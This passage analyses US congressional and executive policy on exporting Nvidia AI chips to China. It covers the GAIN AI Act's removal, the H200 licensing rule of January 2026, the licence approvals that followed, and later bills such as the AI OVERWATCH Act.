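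The main reply is that China is short of computing power, so each chip sold there adds to what its developers can do. Suppose Chinese companies want ten units of computing power and Huawei can make four. If Nvidia sells them the other six, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with ten units instead of four. Nvidia takes sales from Huawei only once Huawei can make more than four. Until then, Nvidia can only hold down the price Huawei charges, which would still leave Huawei with somewhat less money for research and new factories.

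Much of this depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. Khawam writes that China cannot make advanced chips in the quantity its AI companies want, and that Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's in performance and manufacturing scale. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports that at least $1 billion of high-end Nvidia chips had reached China illegally within three months of tighter controls. Buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips if Huawei could supply them. Sacks's argument is stronger for the years ahead, if Chinese production grows as quickly as he expects.

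A different problem with the premise about dependence is that the Chinese government does not want to be dependent. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, which supported the bill, said the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies rather than coexistence. If Beijing can reserve as much of its market for Huawei as it likes, American sales will not keep Huawei small. Beijing can import the chips that Chinese factories cannot yet make and stop when those factories catch up.

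Using leverage also weakens it. The sudden ban on the H20 in April 2025 gave every Chinese customer a reason to look for other suppliers, and another cutoff would strengthen that reason.

Sacks conceded part of this soon after the bill's defeat. In an interview on 12 December, four days after Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips," and suggested that they wanted semiconductor independence (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). A Chinese refusal weakens his case for selling the chips, but also the case against, because chips that China doesn't buy don't add to its computing power. Some analysts doubted that the refusal was sincere. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better terms.

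### What explains the removal

The House bill never contained the chip measure. That made the measure easier to remove, because House negotiators could hold to their own text, but the negotiators could still have kept it. Limits on American investment in Chinese technology were also in the Senate's bill and missing from the House's, according to Nextgov/FCW, yet MeriTalk reports that the final text included investment restrictions of this kind.

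Another possibility is that the committees responsible for export controls, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, objected. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained in September that the measure was added "outside the regular order of a committee review process". This is weak evidence, since the association also opposed the bill on other grounds. Warren was the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and Banks was a member. Brian Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs, later wrote his own chip export bill, so he had no objection in principle to Congress restricting sales. Either committee might still have resented being bypassed.

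White House opposition is the best-supported explanation. Axios cited four sources for the White House's calls to lawmakers, Bloomberg cited its own sources, and both reported that the measure's prospects were fading as a result. The sources were anonymous, and none described when the negotiators agreed to drop it. Since Wicker and Reed had backed the measure, the resistance probably came from House Republican leaders such as Scalise, whom the White House was calling, but that is an inference.

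Trump failed to get his ban on state AI laws into the same bill, which shows that the White House could not dictate the text. Keeping the GAIN AI Act out was easier because both chambers had to agree to include a disputed measure, so he needed only one of them to refuse.

The effect of Nvidia's lobbying is harder to isolate, because the company and the White House wanted the same thing. Khawam writes that the bill fell "after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia", which doesn't show how much either contributed. Axios credits Huang with convincing key officials that the United States benefits when an American company serves the Chinese market. Nvidia probably had more effect through the administration than through its meetings in Congress. But Sacks had his own argument for selling American chips to China, and he might well have fought the bill without Huang's lobbying.

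## What did the H200 decision change, and what followed?

On 8 December 2025, the day after congressional leaders released their defense bill without the GAIN AI Act, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's MI325X, a roughly comparable chip, and the government would take a 25% cut. In August it had asked for 15% on the H20.

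Trump promised conditions that would protect national security but did not specify them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers".

### How much stronger is the H200?

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with larger and faster memory. Its total processing performance is about 16,000, nearly seven times the H20's 2,368, but its memory bandwidth is only 20 percent higher, at 4,800 gigabytes per second against 4,000. A Chinese company that switched from the H20 to the H200 would therefore gain a great deal in training models but only a little in running finished ones.

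The administration argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That overstated the gap, since Blackwell was one generation ahead of the H200. Transport Topics described the H200 as better than anything China made itself.

A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quotes a report that officials had also looked at Huawei and found its CloudMatrix 384 system as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. If China can already build such machines, the H200 gives it little that is new. But CloudMatrix needs 384 Huawei chips to match 72 Blackwells, more than five for each one. The comparison therefore supports the decision only if Huawei can make chips in very large numbers, which the two sides had long disputed.

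Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Critics worried more about the Chinese military. Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded the licence records because of the chips' military uses, according to a statement from Meeks. Others doubted that any conditions would work, and Lawfare, a legal publication, describes an argument that the only sensible policy was to export no AI chips to China.

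The 25% share raised a legal problem, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government seems to have solved it with an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS requires a US laboratory to test every shipment before it goes to China, so the chips have to enter the US first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds.

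### The January rule and the GAIN certification

BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. Before then it had presumed that it would deny licences for such chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges applications for China and Macau case by case, provided that the chip:

- scores below 21,000 in total processing performance;
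- has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second;
- was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

Blackwell chips such as the B300 are far over the processing limit.

The exporter must also submit a certification, parts of which closely resemble the one in the GAIN AI Act. The table compares it with the certification in S. 3150, the last Senate version of the bill.

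| | S. 3150 | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| First offer to Americans | Public notice, then at least 15 business days | None |
| Late American orders | Any backlog for the chip or a comparable one blocks the export | An export may not delay American orders for any of the company's advanced chips |
| Production capacity | No reduction that the company can reasonably foresee over 12 months | No diversion of foundry capacity from chips for Americans, with no time limit |
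| Better terms for foreign buyers | Forbidden | No condition |
| Limit on quantity | None | Half of the computing power shipped for American use, for the same chip |
| Military use, customer screening, laboratory tests | Not part of the certification | Required |
| No certification | BIS must deny the licence | BIS presumes denial |

Senator Jim Banks later wrote in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule contained the "core principles" of his bill. That is about half right, because BIS adopted the idea that exports should not deprive Americans of chips but dropped the right of first refusal. A chipmaker does not have to announce a planned sale, so an American startup might never learn that 10,000 H200s are about to be shipped to China. If the startup happens to order some anyway, the rule protects it, because an export may not delay new or existing American orders.

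The rule is more lenient than the bill on late orders, and arguably more sensible. A chipmaker that was late on one delivery to an American university could still export 7,000 finished chips, because the export would delay nobody. But the rule counts delays to any of the company's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not avoid the condition by arguing that the H200 and Blackwell are not comparable.

The hardest requirement to meet is showing that an export delays nobody. If IFP was right that making H200s for China delays Blackwells, Nvidia could have certified H200s it already had in stock, but it would have struggled to certify new ones while TSMC's packaging lines were sold out. The certification takes "normal lead times" into account, but BIS did not define them. The bill's definition of a backlog has the same gap.

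Nvidia can send China and Macau at most half as many H200s as it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip came out. The GAIN AI Act has no such limit. Because the count includes past sales, the limit could remain high during a U.S. shortage if Americans had bought many H200s in earlier years. But the rule does discourage chips designed only for China, since a chip with no U.S. shipments would have a limit of zero. Read literally, the rule would exclude even the much weaker H20 unless Nvidia had sold it in the United States.

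BIS was much stricter than the bill about who uses the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list the customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, although it can apply to install them in China.

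However, the bill would have lasted longer than the BIS rule, which the agency issued without asking for public comment and could withdraw the same way. An exporter can also apply before it has the certification, as long as it commits to submitting it before the chips leave.

### What Nvidia sold

The best figures on licences come from records that Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026. The government normally keeps these records confidential, but Mast used his powers under export control law to release them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China.

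By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the chips, about a quarter, across 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD, according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. That did not automatically disqualify them, because the January rule uses the export regulations' definition of military users and does not mention the Pentagon's list.

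Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments of H200s and equivalent chips to China had been "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, had approval to buy them. With sales so small, the government's 25% share cannot have amounted to much.

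The gap has two explanations, which are hard to separate. One is that Beijing did not want the chips, as Sacks had said. Chinese authorities and large technology companies were already hesitating in December 2025 and favoring Huawei's chips. The other is that American licensing was too slow and strict. Nvidia said licensing had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The chipmakers would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without expecting buyers, so Chinese companies probably wanted more than their government was willing to let in.

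In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals it still held. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. It is unclear how much of that, if any, came from H200s.

### From priority to a ban

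In early December 2025, shortly before Trump's decision, senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act to prevent a decision like it. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny licences for 30 months for any chips more powerful than those China could already buy, including the H200. Tom's Hardware lists Iran, North Korea and Russia as the bill's other targets.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December. It treated chip exports like arms sales, requiring the government to notify Congress before licensing any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review a licence and possibly block it. The version that Mast's committee approved 42–2 on 21 January would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at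 least two years.

Sacks opposed this bill, as he had the GAIN AI Act. He endorsed a post on X arguing that it would handicap Trump in dealing with China. The post also blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff for the bill, although 15 Republicans had joined Mast as co-sponsors, according to a Roll Call story on ArcaMax.

Senator Jim Banks took up the proposal in the Senate and announced on 14 July that it was in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, with the ban cut to 18 months. Like the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, it was in the manager's amendment, which also included two related bills. But the Senate had not yet begun to debate the defense bill, and Democrats had just voted against starting because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks republished.

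The AI OVERWATCH Act aims to limit what China can do with AI, so unlike a priority rule, it doesn't depend on American demand. Suppose every American customer has all the Blackwells it wants and Nvidia has 10,000 left over. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia could have certified this and applied to sell them to China, and BIS could have approved the sale. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block the sale for 18 months.

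The bill would keep part of the earlier approach for weaker chips such as the H200. The Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that an export would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity, whereas the chipmaker makes that promise under the GAIN AI Act and the January rule. Officials who had approved a sale would have to defend it to lawmakers. The bill would also rule out blanket approvals.

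The final wording would determine how much power the review gives Congress. Congress can block an arms sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If chip licences followed the same procedure, opponents would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The 30 days would still give them time to publicize a sale and make it politically damaging.

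### The hearing and the new defense bill

Supporters spent the summer and autumn trying to win over the House, where the GAIN AI Act had never made it into the defense bill. In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise asking them to pass the Senate's three chip measures (Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By then there was a spy scandal around Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

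Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He introduced himself as Nvidia's chief executive, although the Associated Press had reported in November that he had stepped down. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, opened by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

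In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first" and to more of them than any other country. This seemed familiar to Banks, who told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against Banks's bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. The $5 million is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

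Huang's principle is less strict than Banks's bill. Nvidia could satisfy it by selling Blackwells to Americans first and H200s to China a year or two later. The GAIN AI Act would have applied to both the H200s and the H20s whenever American orders for comparable chips were late. So Huang could have opposed the bill and still believed what he told the committee. The ban on Blackwell sales fits his principle better than the GAIN AI Act did.

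Scott agreed shortly before the hearing to let the three chip bills into the final defense bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to consent, since House and Senate leaders had already accepted the bills, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026).

Faisal describes what the bills would do:

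- The AI OVERWATCH Act keeps the 18-month ban and the 30-day review, and now also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including those of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies could do it with American permission.

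As of 4 December, Congress had not published the text but was expected to do so within days. Trump's position was harder to predict. The White House had taken no public position on the three bills when they entered the Senate's package in July. On 20 November 2026, a few days after the administration had moved to cut off China's remote access to the newest chips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place." Trump could accept an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales without changing his policy. Letting Congress review each H200 licence would be a larger concession, because Bessent had just said that sales of Nvidia's older chips needed no further limits.
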